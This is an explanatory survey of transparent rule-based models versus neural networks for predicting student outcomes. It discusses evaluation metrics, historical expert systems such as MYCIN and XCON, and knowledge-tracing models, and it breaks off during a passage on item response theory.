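# Symbolic and Sub-Symbolic Models in Educational Prediction: Transparency and Predictive Accuracy

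## Symbolic and sub-symbolic models, and how prediction is scored

Schools, universities and tutoring programs record students' answers, grades, attendance and clicks in learning platforms. Educational prediction uses these records to estimate something not yet known about a student, such as whether the next answer will be right, what the final mark will be, or whether the student will leave before finishing. Researchers in this field, educational data mining, use models ranging from a handful of if-then rules to neural networks with thousands or millions of numerical weights. Many of them hold that neural networks predict better, but that nobody can trace the networks' predictions back to reasons. The size of this trade-off depends on which models count as readable and how predictions are scored, and researchers agree on neither.

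### What schools predict, and what they do with it

Tutoring software predicts whether a student will answer the next question correctly. In *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models*, Pelánek (2015) describes using this prediction to decide whether the student has mastered a topic and can move on, and to pick exercises of suitable difficulty. A single error does little harm, perhaps a few unnecessary exercises or a topic left too early, but the software makes these decisions thousands of times a day. The best-known models for the task are Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which has four parameters per skill, and Deep Knowledge Tracing, a neural network that uses the student's whole sequence of past answers.

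Predicting a grade or a test score usually means looking further ahead. Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, used a web-based assessment that 453 Estonian pupils took in Grade 3 to predict their results in the Grade 7 national mathematics test. Such predictions normally inform decisions about who gets extra help, which is scarce. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, included this limit in their test on Portuguese school records, where the model predicts who will fail the final year and the school can offer special tutoring to at most a quarter of the students. Such a school needs the students most likely to fail to be at the top of the list, but it can tolerate many ranking errors further down.

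When predicting dropout, timing matters as much as correctness, since even a perfect forecast comes too late to help if it arrives the week before a student leaves. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), a university study, sorts students into 13 typical trajectories using only their first year and a half of records, while the average time to dropout is 2.8 years. Software that flags students in this way so that staff can act is called an early warning system. Staff may respond with a phone call, a meeting with an adviser or a conversation with the parents, and someone has to be able to explain why the student was flagged.

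### Two families of model

Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026) give the usual definitions in *Symbols and Neurons*. Symbolic models work with discrete units that people can interpret, such as rules, trees or logical statements. Sub-symbolic models, of which neural networks are the standard example, work with numbers. What they have learned is spread across those numbers, and no single number represents a fact.

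The Estonian data provide an example of each kind of model. One rule that Hooshyar and colleagues' software found predicts a low result in factual mathematics if a pupil's attention score is at most 0.36 and text-comprehension score is at most 0.10, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In the training data, 35 pupils met both conditions, and 32 of them were low performers. A teacher can check the rule against a pupil's file, dispute it, or delete it without changing the other rules. The same researchers also trained a neural network with layers of 64, 32 and 1 artificial neurons on these pupils' data. It has 2,048 weights between the first two layers alone. No single weight represents attention or reading, and deleting one would change the predictions for many pupils in ways that nobody could foresee by looking at it.

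(Neural-symbolic models, which build rules into a neural network or extract rules from one, have a foot in both families.)

### A disputed border

Some models are harder to classify as symbolic or sub-symbolic. A random forest predicts by a vote among many decision trees, each of which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Hooshyar and colleagues note that how these models are classified depends on the principle used. If the principle is how a model represents knowledge, the random forest is symbolic because its trees consist of readable tests, while logistic regression is sub-symbolic because it consists of numbers. If the principle is explainability, the random forest is sub-symbolic because nobody can keep a hundred trees in mind at once, while logistic regression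 is symbolic because a short list of weights shows which inputs raise the prediction and which lower it. Bayesian networks, which connect variables by conditional probabilities, are classified the same way as logistic regression under both principles.

Hooshyar and colleagues classified the models by knowledge representation. The table adds the other classification, along with the scores for factual mathematics on the version of the data with about as many low performers as high performers. The scores are AUC values in percent. AUC measures how often a model correctly ranks a randomly chosen low performer against a randomly chosen high performer, and chance is 50.

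| Model | By knowledge representation | By explainability | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | symbolic | symbolic | 53 |
| Rule induction | symbolic | symbolic | 65 |
| Random forest | symbolic | sub-symbolic | 67 |
| Logistic regression | sub-symbolic | symbolic | 70 |
| Bayesian network | sub-symbolic | symbolic | 70 |
| Neural network | sub-symbolic | sub-symbolic | 64 |

Under the classification they chose, the best sub-symbolic score beats the best symbolic one, 70 to 67. Under the other, the same six numbers give the symbolic family the win, also 70 to 67. The results for conceptual mathematics flip in the same way, at 70 to 68. No model changed between the two counts, only the labels. As a contest it was close to a draw in any case: 349 of the 453 pupils went into training, which leaves about a hundred for the test, and with so few a gap of two or three points is well within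 chance. (The logistic regression was also a kernel version, a variant that can bend the line between the two groups, though the setting the researchers report, a plain dot product, should leave that line straight.)

Other authors draw the line between interpretable and black-box models in different places. *The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) classes random forests as black boxes, along with neural networks, and so do Bell and colleagues. *Machine Learning for Public Administration Research, with Application to Organizational Reputation* (2018) lists random forests and gradient boosted trees (long series of small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) among "highly interpretable" white-box methods. Within education, *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* chooses a random forest as the best balance between accuracy and interpretability.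 When two articles disagree about whether interpretable models predict as well as black boxes, the reason may be that one counts random forests as interpretable and the other counts them as black boxes. A claim that one family predicts better is therefore of little use without a list of the models in each family.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, asked whether all the models in a class that researchers have declared interpretable are equally interpretable. They plainly are not. Stan and colleagues warn that symbolic form alone does not guarantee transparency, which also depends heavily on how many conditions a rule has, how deep a tree goes and whether the names in the model mean anything to the reader. A decision tree with a thousand leaves is fully symbolic but hard to follow. It seems better, then, to treat transparency as a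 property of the particular trained model, and to call a model "transparent" only if a person can follow its full route from input to prediction.

### Three senses of transparency

Even that definition covers only one of the things people mean by transparency. They may want a model they can read, they may want its owner to publish it, or they may want an explanation of one decision, usually one about themselves or their child. A system can meet any one of these demands without meeting the others.

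Publishing a model does not make it understandable. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, makes this point about generalized additive models, which researchers routinely call "glass-box". These models give each input its own score, which one can plot as a curve, and add the scores up. A common extension also scores pairs of inputs, which one can plot as contour maps. Every part of such a model is visible, but Koike argues that the curves and maps current software learns are often too jagged for a practitioner to interpret or check against what is known about the subject. A neural network would be even harder to understand, even if a university published all its weights.

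A simple model can still be secret. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define a black box as a formula that is either too complicated for any human to understand or proprietary. Their example of a proprietary formula is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Nobody outside the company knows its formula, and it seems to be no more accurate than a very small decision tree. An education vendor could likewise sell a risk score that is just a five-line points table and refuse to show the table, even though every teacher in the school could understand it.

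The student's own question is narrower. Hooshyar and Yang (2021), in *Neural-symbolic computing*, phrase it roughly as why am I the one at risk? If the model is a decision tree, the answer is the path that this student took through it, which may be short even when the whole tree is too big to take in. They imagine a case in which the path shows that the system flagged a student mainly for being introverted and not chatting with classmates online. This explanation is useful because it exposes a bad reason, which the student can then contest. A neural network has no such path. Methods such as SHAP and LIME instead use a second procedure to compute a post-hoc explanation, which may not match what the network did.

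Rudin and colleagues also distinguish these cases. For tabular data, they generally prefer a model whose full calculations people can understand to one where people can understand only the predictions. This preference makes sense for a head teacher or an auditor, who has to judge the system over all students, but a parent might reasonably accept understanding only the predictions.

### Scoring a prediction

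Suppose a college has 1,000 students, of whom 100 will drop out. A model flags 150, and 60 of those are among the 100.

| | Drop out | Stay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged students who do drop out (60 of 150, or 40%). Recall is the share of dropouts whom the model flagged (60 of 100, or 60%). Accuracy is the share of all students whom the model classified correctly (60 plus 810 of 1,000, or 87%). Flagging nobody would give an accuracy of 90%. When the outcome is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how rare it is, so a model with an accuracy in the high eighties can be worse than having no model, or it can find most of the students who need help.

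Most models produce a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a student is flagged. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision and reduce recall. *Which CS1 Students Will Fail?* (2026) reports this trade-off for a logistic regression model in a computing course that 34.5% of the students failed. At a threshold of 0.4, recall was about 0.92 and precision about 0.50. At 0.65, recall fell to 0.81 and precision rose to about 0.70. Scaled to a thousand students, the lower threshold would flag about 635 and the higher one about 400, but the higher one would miss about 38 more of those who fail. Which is better depends on how many advisers the department has and on how an unnecessary conversation affects a student who was doing fine.

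AUC (area under the curve) avoids the choice of threshold by measuring only how well the model ranks students. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher risk than a randomly chosen student who stays, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The college above has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the model only flags students and gives no probabilities, it ranks 48,600 pairs correctly and 3,600 wrongly, and the other 37,800 are tied. Ties count half, so the AUC is 0.75.

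Researchers usually report AUC by default, and Pelánek thinks they should be more critical of it. He compares two models of students practising geography that have almost the same AUC (0.792 and 0.784) and similar-looking curves. However, the same threshold corresponds to quite different points on the two curves. Software that moves students on at a fixed probability would therefore treat them differently depending on which model it used, and AUC doesn't reflect this difference. AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin and colleagues mention a fertility-medicine model whose published AUC was too high because the sample contained many obvious cases. Including students who stopped logging in a month ago would presumably inflate a dropout model's AUC in the same way.

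If the software or the adviser uses the probability itself, the probability has to be right, and ranking is no longer enough. A model is well calibrated if, among the students to whom it gives a 40% risk, about 40% do drop out. Log-loss is a score that punishes departures from this, and punishes confident errors most of all. With *p* for the predicted probability, *o* for the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and *n* for the number of predictions, it is

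log-loss = −(1/*n*) Σ [ *o* ln *p* + (1 − *o*) ln(1 − *p*) ]

and lower is better. Pelánek illustrates it with a student who answers correctly 70% of the time. A model that always predicts 0.7 has an expected log-loss of 0.61, and one that always predicts 0.9 has 0.76, so the truthful model wins, as it should. Mean absolute error, which some studies of student models have used, prefers the wrong one (0.34 against 0.42).

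Suppose the model in the college example gives each of its 150 flagged students a risk of 40% and everybody else 5%, close to the actual rates of 40% and 4.7%. Its log-loss is 0.26. Now suppose a second model gives the same 150 students a risk of 80% and everybody else the same 5%. The ranking is identical, so AUC stays at 0.75. With a threshold of, say, 20%, precision, recall and accuracy also stay the same. But the log-loss rises to 0.32, hardly better than the 0.33 from giving all thousand students a risk of 10%. An adviser who trusted the 80% figure would treat 90 students who were going to stay as very likely to leave.

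Errors of this size occur in practice. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) measured the average gap between predicted and observed dropout risk at three points in time. For a random survival forest, a random forest adapted to predict when an event will happen, the gap was between 0.012 and 0.016. For one version of XGBoost, a popular program for gradient boosted trees, it was between 0.124 and 0.218, or about 22 percentage points at worst. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) describes calibration as critical for allocating limited support fairly, and adjusts its models' probabilities to match observed failure rates. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026) reports ranking, calibration and performance at a fixed threshold separately, which seems sensible because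 a model can do well on one and badly on another.

These scores mean little unless they are computed on students who were not in the training data. The Estonian rule list correctly classified 281 of its 349 training pupils (81%), but 67% of new pupils.

### The trade-off as a question with an answer

Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* makes the familiar claim that machine learning, and neural networks in particular, often involve a trade-off between performance and explainability. The best-known reply, Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), calls it a myth that this trade-off must exist. It also objects to the comparisons used to support the claim, arguing that setting a 1984 decision-tree algorithm against a 2018 deep network is not a fair test of interpretable models. The dispute cannot be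 settled in such general terms, because each side can always produce another data set.

A narrower question does have an answer. For a given task and data set, how much accuracy does a school give up by using the best transparent model? Bertsimas and colleagues supply a formal version. Let *c*(*m*) be the error of a model *m*, and let *L*(*m*) measure how hard the model is to read, for example by the number of splits in a tree or of non-zero weights in a regression. Then find the model that

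minimises *c*(*m*) subject to *L*(*m*) ≤ ℓ

and repeat this for stricter and looser limits ℓ. The result is a curve, and the price of interpretability is the error one could still shed by loosening the limit. On the data used for fitting, the price can never be negative, since a search without limits includes every model that the limited search could have found. On new students it can be, because a flexible model may have learned accidents of the old ones.

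Thinking of the trade-off as a curve also removes some of the apparent disagreement. Rudin and colleagues deny that there is evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, especially for extremely small models. Whether readability reduces accuracy therefore depends a good deal on how small a model must be to count as readable. It also depends on the data. Koike restricted an additive model to fifteen smooth bumps, each easy to plot and describe, and compared it with the usual unrestricted kind. The restriction raised the typical error from 49 to 66 on a set of bicycle-hire records, but did not worsen prediction on the Titanic passenger list (AUC 0.869 against 0.865).

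Comparisons between black-box and interpretable models most often go wrong by not using the best model of each kind. In Bell and colleagues' Portuguese data, with tutoring for a quarter of the students, the best black box was XGBoost, with an accuracy of 0.89 and a precision of 0.77 among the 25% of students with the highest predicted risk. Logistic regression, which they count as interpretable, reached 0.88 and 0.77, so it was one point less accurate and equally precise. A decision tree, also interpretable, reached only 0.82 and 0.58, so a study that compared XGBoost with the tree alone would report that transparency lowers accuracy by seven points and precision by nineteen. (Some of the inputs included information from the year the models were predicting, which inflates all of these scores.) The gap also depends on the measure. In the same researchers' second task, picking out high-priced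 houses for tax inspection, the best black box was again only one point ahead in accuracy, but seven points ahead in precision among the top quarter.

A fair comparison must also use the best black-box model, which need not be a neural network. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that gradient boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on data in tables, the form most school records take.

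Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets. When the task was to predict a quantity, the methods ranked in a fairly stable order, with two in front. There was no stable order when the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as pass or fail, or stay or leave. The measurable features of a data set were also little help in predicting which method would do well on it, so one has to try several. If a study tries a single transparent model and it scores some points below a black box, that gap is the most accuracy one would have to give up for transparency against that black box, and a better transparent model might narrow it.

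## Case histories of rule-based systems: clear reasoning, hard to scale

Software learned the Estonian rule about attention and text comprehension from data, but in the 1970s and 1980s rules mostly came from people. Programmers interviewed experts, wrote down their answers as if-then rules, and had a computer apply the rules to new cases. These programs, called expert systems, advised doctors, checked orders for computers and diagnosed errors in children's arithmetic. Several worked well, but their builders also wrote frankly about the problems they had, which rarely involved people being unable to read a rule.

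### From facts to a conclusion

A rule-based system consists of facts about a case, a set of if-then rules, and a program that matches the two. When the facts meet all of a rule's conditions, the rule "fires" and its conclusion becomes a new fact, which may in turn help to fire another rule. This process is called chaining. Suppose a college uses three rules:

1. If a student has missed more than 10% of classes this term, then attendance is poor.
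2. If a student has two or more assignments overdue, then the student is behind with work.
3. If attendance is poor and the student is behind with work, then the student is at risk.

Ana has missed 9 of 60 classes and has three assignments overdue. Rule 1 fires because she has missed 15% of her classes, and rule 2 fires because she has more than two assignments overdue. Neither conclusion was in her file, but together they fire rule 3. If the program records each step, it can print a trace: at risk (rule 3), because attendance is poor (rule 1, 15% missed) and she is behind with work (rule 2, three overdue). An adviser can check this against the register and may find that six of the nine absences were due to a hospital stay.

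Forward chaining starts from the facts and works out what follows from them. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether Ana is at risk, finds the rules that could answer it, and tries to determine whether their conditions hold, one at a time. This is useful when facts are hard to collect. If Ana's attendance were fine, the program would not need to look up her assignments.

### MYCIN and GUIDON

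Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose serious infections and recommend drugs. It used backward chaining and asked the doctor questions. Its builders cared from early on about tracing its reasoning. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and laypeople are more likely to accept such a program if it can explain its actions. A doctor could therefore respond to any question by typing WHY to ask for the reason behind it.

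Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reproduces a session about a patient with meningitis. The program's 23rd question was whether the patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The doctor typed WHY three times, and each time the program replied with a rule. Under the first, a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. Under the second, a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. Under the third, rule 543, corticosteroids point to *E. coli* and two other organisms if the patient has bacterial meningitis and the evidence is only circumstantial. These replies were the program's actual reasoning, and they connected an odd-looking question to the diagnosis.

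Clancey and his colleagues then built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. They had assumed that rules taken from experts would make sense to learners, and were surprised by how little the explanations helped students. One rule was that patients under 8 should not get the antibiotic tetracycline. Clancey understood what the rule said but could not see why it was correct. The drug settles in growing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the program contained neither fact. A student needs those facts to work out that a life-threatening infection might justify the drug anyway.

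When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or gave reasons slowly and tentatively, so the people who wrote the rules weren't careless in leaving those reasons out. The intermediate steps are the same from patient to patient, and an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) also note in *Expert Systems* that programs reasoning from first principles were usually too slow for large practical problems on the computers of the time, so builders settled for the experts' ready-made tactics.

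Other knowledge was sometimes hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. Some rules tested whether a patient was over 17 before testing for alcoholism, because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics, but nothing marked the age condition as different from any other. MYCIN tried the rules themselves in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. It could therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids for no medical reason, because the alcoholism rule had a lower number. The certainty factors were also hard to interpret. Rule 543 gave *E. coli* a factor of 0.4, which looks like a probability, but according to Clancey, such figures in MYCIN's causal rules generally mixed how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was to consider it when choosing treatment.

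Clancey's group supplied some of the missing reasons by writing a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and causes symptoms. Its explanation of the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics may inhale throat secretions, which carries organisms to the lungs, and that their defences are weak. However, someone had to work out this extra knowledge by hand. The causal account also could not simply replace the rules, because a doctor usually cannot observe most of its steps and has to assume that they happened.

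The college's rules have the same gap. Ana's trace shows that absence counted against her, but not whether absence matters because she missed the teaching or because students who are ill, working nights or unhappy tend to be absent. The adviser would respond differently in each case. A trace shows how the system reached its result, which is enough for finding mistakes. Deciding what to do about the result takes knowledge that the rule's author may have had but did not write down. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey concluded that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design fits the practices of the people using it.

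### XCON and the cost of keeping rules true

XCON, originally called R1, checked orders for computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers chose from hundreds of parts, and some orders lacked an essential cable or combined parts that would not work together. The program added what was missing and drew up a plan of where everything went. *R1* (McDermott, 1980) describes the June 1980 version, which had 772 rules. A typical order had about 90 components, and during a formal test the program fired an average of 1,056 rules per order. Six experts spent one to two hours on each of the 50 test orders and found 12 pieces of faulty knowledge. McDermott corrected the rules responsible, and the program then got all the orders right.

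XCON was a commercial success. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon* reports that by 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. DEC had earlier failed to do the same job with a conventional program, so XCON is evidence that rules can handle complicated work.

The program was hard to maintain. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* (1984), an account from inside DEC, calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon University, to take over the program, which had by then grown to about 1,000 rules. By the time Polit wrote, it had 2,500. DEC set up training for future maintainers, with fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200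 rules after seven years, about half of which changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and DEC was rewriting it in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

XCON was hard to maintain partly because of how it stored its knowledge. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes a later program at the telephone company AT&T, where some products changed nearly as fast as DEC's. Its builders put most of the knowledge into structured descriptions of each product, with rules attached, in a language simple enough for the computer to check for contradictions. The language lacked "not" and a full version of "or", but the builders report no major problems from this. They also report that errors were often found before the program ran, and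 that product experts could read the descriptions with a little help. A symbolic system can therefore be easier to maintain than XCON was, although people at AT&T still had to enter every change to the products.

### Subtraction errors and the pupils nobody could diagnose

The best-known attempt to describe pupils' mistakes with rules concerned subtraction. A child who works out 63 − 29 as 46, an example from Ben-Zeev, has probably taken the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. Researchers call such a faulty procedure a bug. The programs BUGGY and DEBUGGY compared a pupil's answers with those that each known bug would produce. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accepted a new bug only if it reproduced a pupil's answers to an entire test, digit by digit.

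A successful diagnosis of this kind gives a teacher much more information than a probability does. The child with the smaller-from-larger bug should answer 52 − 17 with 45 but get 58 − 23 right, because no column needs borrowing. A model that predicts only whether the next answer will be correct might treat this child as knowing subtraction about half the time.

By the time Brown and VanLehn's group had analysed several thousand tests, only a small number of new bugs were still being added to their catalogue. Yet Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this type could not diagnose about 50% of the children they analysed. If most of those failures came from bugs missing from the catalogue, many new ones should have kept appearing. It seems more likely that many children do not follow one faulty procedure throughout a test. Some errors are slips,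 where the child knows what to do but does something else. An online summary of repair theory also quotes VanLehn (1990) on "bug migration", in which pupils shift back and forth between bugs.

Repair theory was an attempt to explain bugs as well as list them. It assumes that a pupil has learned an incomplete procedure, gets stuck (for example, when borrowing from a zero) and improvises a way to carry on. Different improvisations produce different bugs, so a pupil's answers can look inconsistent even when the underlying gap stays the same. The theory replaces a long list of bugs with a few principles for deleting steps and patching the result, and it can predict bugs that nobody has yet recorded. Brown and VanLehn admitted that the part that generates incomplete procedures had known inadequacies. Even a perfect version would only list the repairs a pupil could make, and a teacher would need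 probabilities to predict which one the pupil will try on a given day.

Cognitive tutors, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, apply rules while a student works through an exercise. Developers write rules for the correct steps and for common wrong ones, and the software compares each step the student takes with these rules, so it can give a hint as soon as the student goes wrong. The developers have to foresee every reasonable route through a problem, or the tutor will treat a correct but unexpected solution as a mistake.

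Developers of such tutors measure development effort in hours of expert work per hour of instruction. In McDermott's account, XCON had fewer than 200 domain rules after four months and almost three times as many after eight. That is at most three or four rules per working day, not counting the time of the experts who checked them. If an hour of algebra instruction needed fifty rules (an invented figure), writing them at that pace would take about fourteen working days, or over a hundred hours, before anyone wrote a hint or tried the lesson on a class. The algebra rules would, however, stay accurate for longer than XCON's rules about disk drives.

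### Why rule sets turn brittle

Stan and colleagues describe early expert systems as traceable but brittle, and hard to scale in complex, noisy settings. A brittle system works on the cases its designers anticipated but fails abruptly on others. The case histories suggest several separate causes for these problems, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Extracting knowledge from experts is expensive, a problem known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Hooshyar and colleagues list it as a main drawback of symbolic methods in education. More money helps only up to a point, since paying the physicians who could not justify their own rules more would not have enabled them to do so. An experienced teacher who "just knows" that a pupil is about to give up may be in the same position.

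Then there are exceptions. Ten yes/no facts about a student can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and thirty can combine in 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. No expert has to write a billion rules, because a rule covers every case that meets its conditions, whatever the other facts are. With thirty facts, a rule with two conditions covers a quarter of all the combinations, about 268 million. But the expert has only ever met a tiny fraction of those, and some of the rest will be exceptions. When DEC's experts found a mistake, McDermott either changed the rule's conditions or split the rule into two that told apart situations the old one had treated alike. Each split made the program more accurate and the rule set longer. (The same arithmetic troubles anyone who learns from data, since a college with a thousand students has records of fewer than one in a million of the combinations.)

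Rules also affect each other, so changing one can change the results of others. Hooshyar and colleagues credit rule-based systems with modularity, meaning that one can change a rule without disrupting the rest, but this holds only for the wording of the other rules. Suppose the college lowers the limit in rule 1 from 10% to 5% so that the registrar can send attendance letters earlier. More students now count as poor attenders, so rule 3 flags more students as at risk, although nobody changed it, and the advisers may not know why their list has grown. Three rules form only 3 pairs, which one person can check. XCON grew from 772 rules to 6,200, about eight times as many, and the number of pairs grew about 65-fold, from about 298,000 to about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, and in 1980 an average rule had only three others that could fire directly after it, but the maintainer has to know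 which three. Clancey's group came to see their rules as something to design and maintain as a whole.

Plain rules also cannot express degrees. At the college, a student who has missed 6 of 60 classes has acceptable attendance and one who has missed 7 has poor attendance, and rule 3 treats 7 absences the same as 40. The rules therefore produce an unranked list of flagged students, which is awkward for a school that can tutor only some of them. Builders can attach numbers to rules, as MYCIN's did, but those numbers are only judgments until someone checks them against outcomes. Cognitive tutors eventually used rules to identify which skill a step requires and Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to estimate the probability that the student has mastered it.

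Finally, rules go out of date unless someone updates them. Wright and colleagues cite DEC's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. School subjects change more slowly, but a ministry may move fractions to an earlier grade, or a university may begin recording lectures, which changes what a missed class indicates. The rules still fire as before, and nothing in the trace shows that they are out of date. Statistical models also go out of date, but a teacher can correct a hand-written rule on the day a new curriculum arrives, whereas a model that learns from outcomes can't adjust until there are outcomes under that curriculum.

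### Rules learned from data

None of these systems learned its rules from records, which would have avoided most of the work of interviewing experts. The usual way to grow a decision tree is to try every available yes/no question, keep the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeat the search within each of the two groups. Suppose 40 of 200 students drop out, 30 of them among the 50 with poor attendance and 10 among the other 150. Predicting that only the poor attenders drop out gives 20 + 10 = 30 errors, while predicting that everyone stays gives 40. If no other question does better, attendance goes at the top of the tree. Most programs use a subtler measure than the number of errors, but they search the same way. A rule list is similar, but it is a series of if-then rules read from the top until one applies. Stan and colleagues note that learning such rules directly from data is still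 an active line of research.

Learned trees are unstable, however. Suppose splitting students by attendance gives 30 errors and splitting them by overdue assignments gives 31, so attendance comes first in the tree. The registrar then finds that two students who stayed had been absent far more than the records showed. Attendance now gives 32 errors, so overdue assignments come first, and every question further down may change too. The new tree might predict almost as well as the old one, but its explanation is quite different. A college that had read the first tree as showing why its students leave would have launched an attendance campaign based on two incorrect records.

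They also overfit, which means they pick up chance patterns in the training data. Thirty yes/no facts form 435 pairs, each with four possible combinations of answers, giving 1,740 possible rules with two conditions. If each rule applies to five pupils, half of all pupils fail, and none of the facts is related to failing, all five pupils under a given rule will still fail with a probability of 1 in 32, so about 54 of the rules will look perfect by chance. The Estonian rule list probably overfit somewhat, since it did so much worse on new pupils than on its training data.

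Researchers can reduce overfitting by requiring each rule to cover more pupils, pruning branches that do not improve predictions on new data, and keeping the model short. Instability is harder to fix while keeping the model readable. The standard remedy is a random forest, which grows each tree on a slightly different sample. Researchers can instead build hand-written rules into a neural network, but both methods give up the single readable tree.

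Learning rules from data worsens the problem Clancey found in MYCIN. The doctor who supplied the tetracycline rule had a reason for it, or once had one. Clancey distinguishes causal rules, whose mechanism people understand, from empirical associations, and a newly learned rule is always an association. A teacher can often supply a plausible reason afterwards, but it is also easy to find plausible reasons for the 54 lucky rules.

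Small hand-written rule sets avoid much of this when the task is narrow, and some of them last. Chicago has used a rule with two conditions, one about credits and one about failed courses, for more than two decades to judge whether first-year high-school students are on track to graduate. The school defines credits and failures itself and seldom redefines them, whereas DEC kept replacing the products that XCON's rules described. The two yes/no conditions also sort students into only four groups, so staff can look at past students in each group and see whether the rule treats them sensibly. This simplicity also limits the rule, which cannot rank students within a group.

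## Theory: why neural networks can predict better, and when they need not

Chicago's on-track rule sorts students into a few groups, but tutoring software needs a probability for every student on every question. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing (BKT) and Deep Knowledge Tracing (DKT) both estimate this probability from the same record of right and wrong answers, but DKT can have hundreds of thousands of weights. It is fairly easy to see what the extra weights can add, but harder to say whether a readable model could add the same things.

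### Four numbers per skill

Corbett and Anderson introduced BKT in the mid-1990s. It assumes that a student either has or has not mastered a skill, and that a tutor cannot observe which. Students who have mastered the skill sometimes slip, and students who have not sometimes guess correctly. *StanBKT* (2026) presents BKT as a special case of the hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a changing hidden state from imperfect evidence.

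The four parameters are the probability that the student has mastered the skill before the first exercise (*L*), the probability of learning it during any one exercise (*T*), the probability of guessing right without it (*G*) and the probability of slipping despite it (*S*). Suppose Mia is practising the addition of fractions, and that for this skill *L* is 0.30, *T* is 0.10, *G* is 0.20 and *S* is 0.10. Her first answer will be right if she knows the skill and does not slip, or if she does not know it and guesses well:

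P(right) = *L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G* = 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.41

She gets it right. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of mastery is the share of that 0.41 that comes from knowing the skill:

*L* after a right answer = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*] = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.659

She may also have learned something by doing the exercise, so there is a learning step:

*L* for the next exercise = *L* + (1 − *L*)*T* = 0.659 + 0.341 × 0.10 = 0.693

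Putting 0.693 into the first equation gives a probability of 0.685 that her next answer will be right. Suppose it is wrong. Now the model needs the share of wrong answers that comes from slips:

*L* after a wrong answer = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)] = 0.0693 / 0.3151 = 0.220

The learning step raises this to 0.298, so after one right and one wrong answer the estimate for Mia is almost exactly where it started. The same two answers in the opposite order would have raised it to 0.491, because a success after a failure may mean she learned the skill in between.

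BKT is transparent because a teacher with a calculator can check every step. It consists of numbers, however, so it is symbolic only if one classifies models by explainability. It is also rigid. According to *Learning meets Assessment* (2018), the standard version treats each skill as independent of the others, assumes that a student never forgets a skill once learned, and uses the same parameters for every student.

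### Counts and abilities

Performance Factors Analysis (PFA) has no hidden state. It counts a student's past successes *W* and failures *F* on a skill and puts them into a logistic regression:

P(right) = σ(β + γ*W* + δ*F*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. β reflects how easy the skill is, and γ and δ give the effect of each success and failure. With invented values of β = −0.4, γ = 0.4 and δ = −0.1, Mia would start at 0.40 and reach 0.475 after one right and one wrong answer. Vie and Kashima (2023), in *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model*, point out that the counts discard the order of the answers. PFA therefore gives 0.475 either way, while BKT predicts 0.41 if the right answer came first and 0.54 if it came second. But PFA can handle a question that needs several skills by adding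 their terms, while BKT expects one skill per exercise.

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing and compares the student's ability *a* with the question's difficulty *b*. A version that allows for guessing, with probability *c*, is

P(right) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

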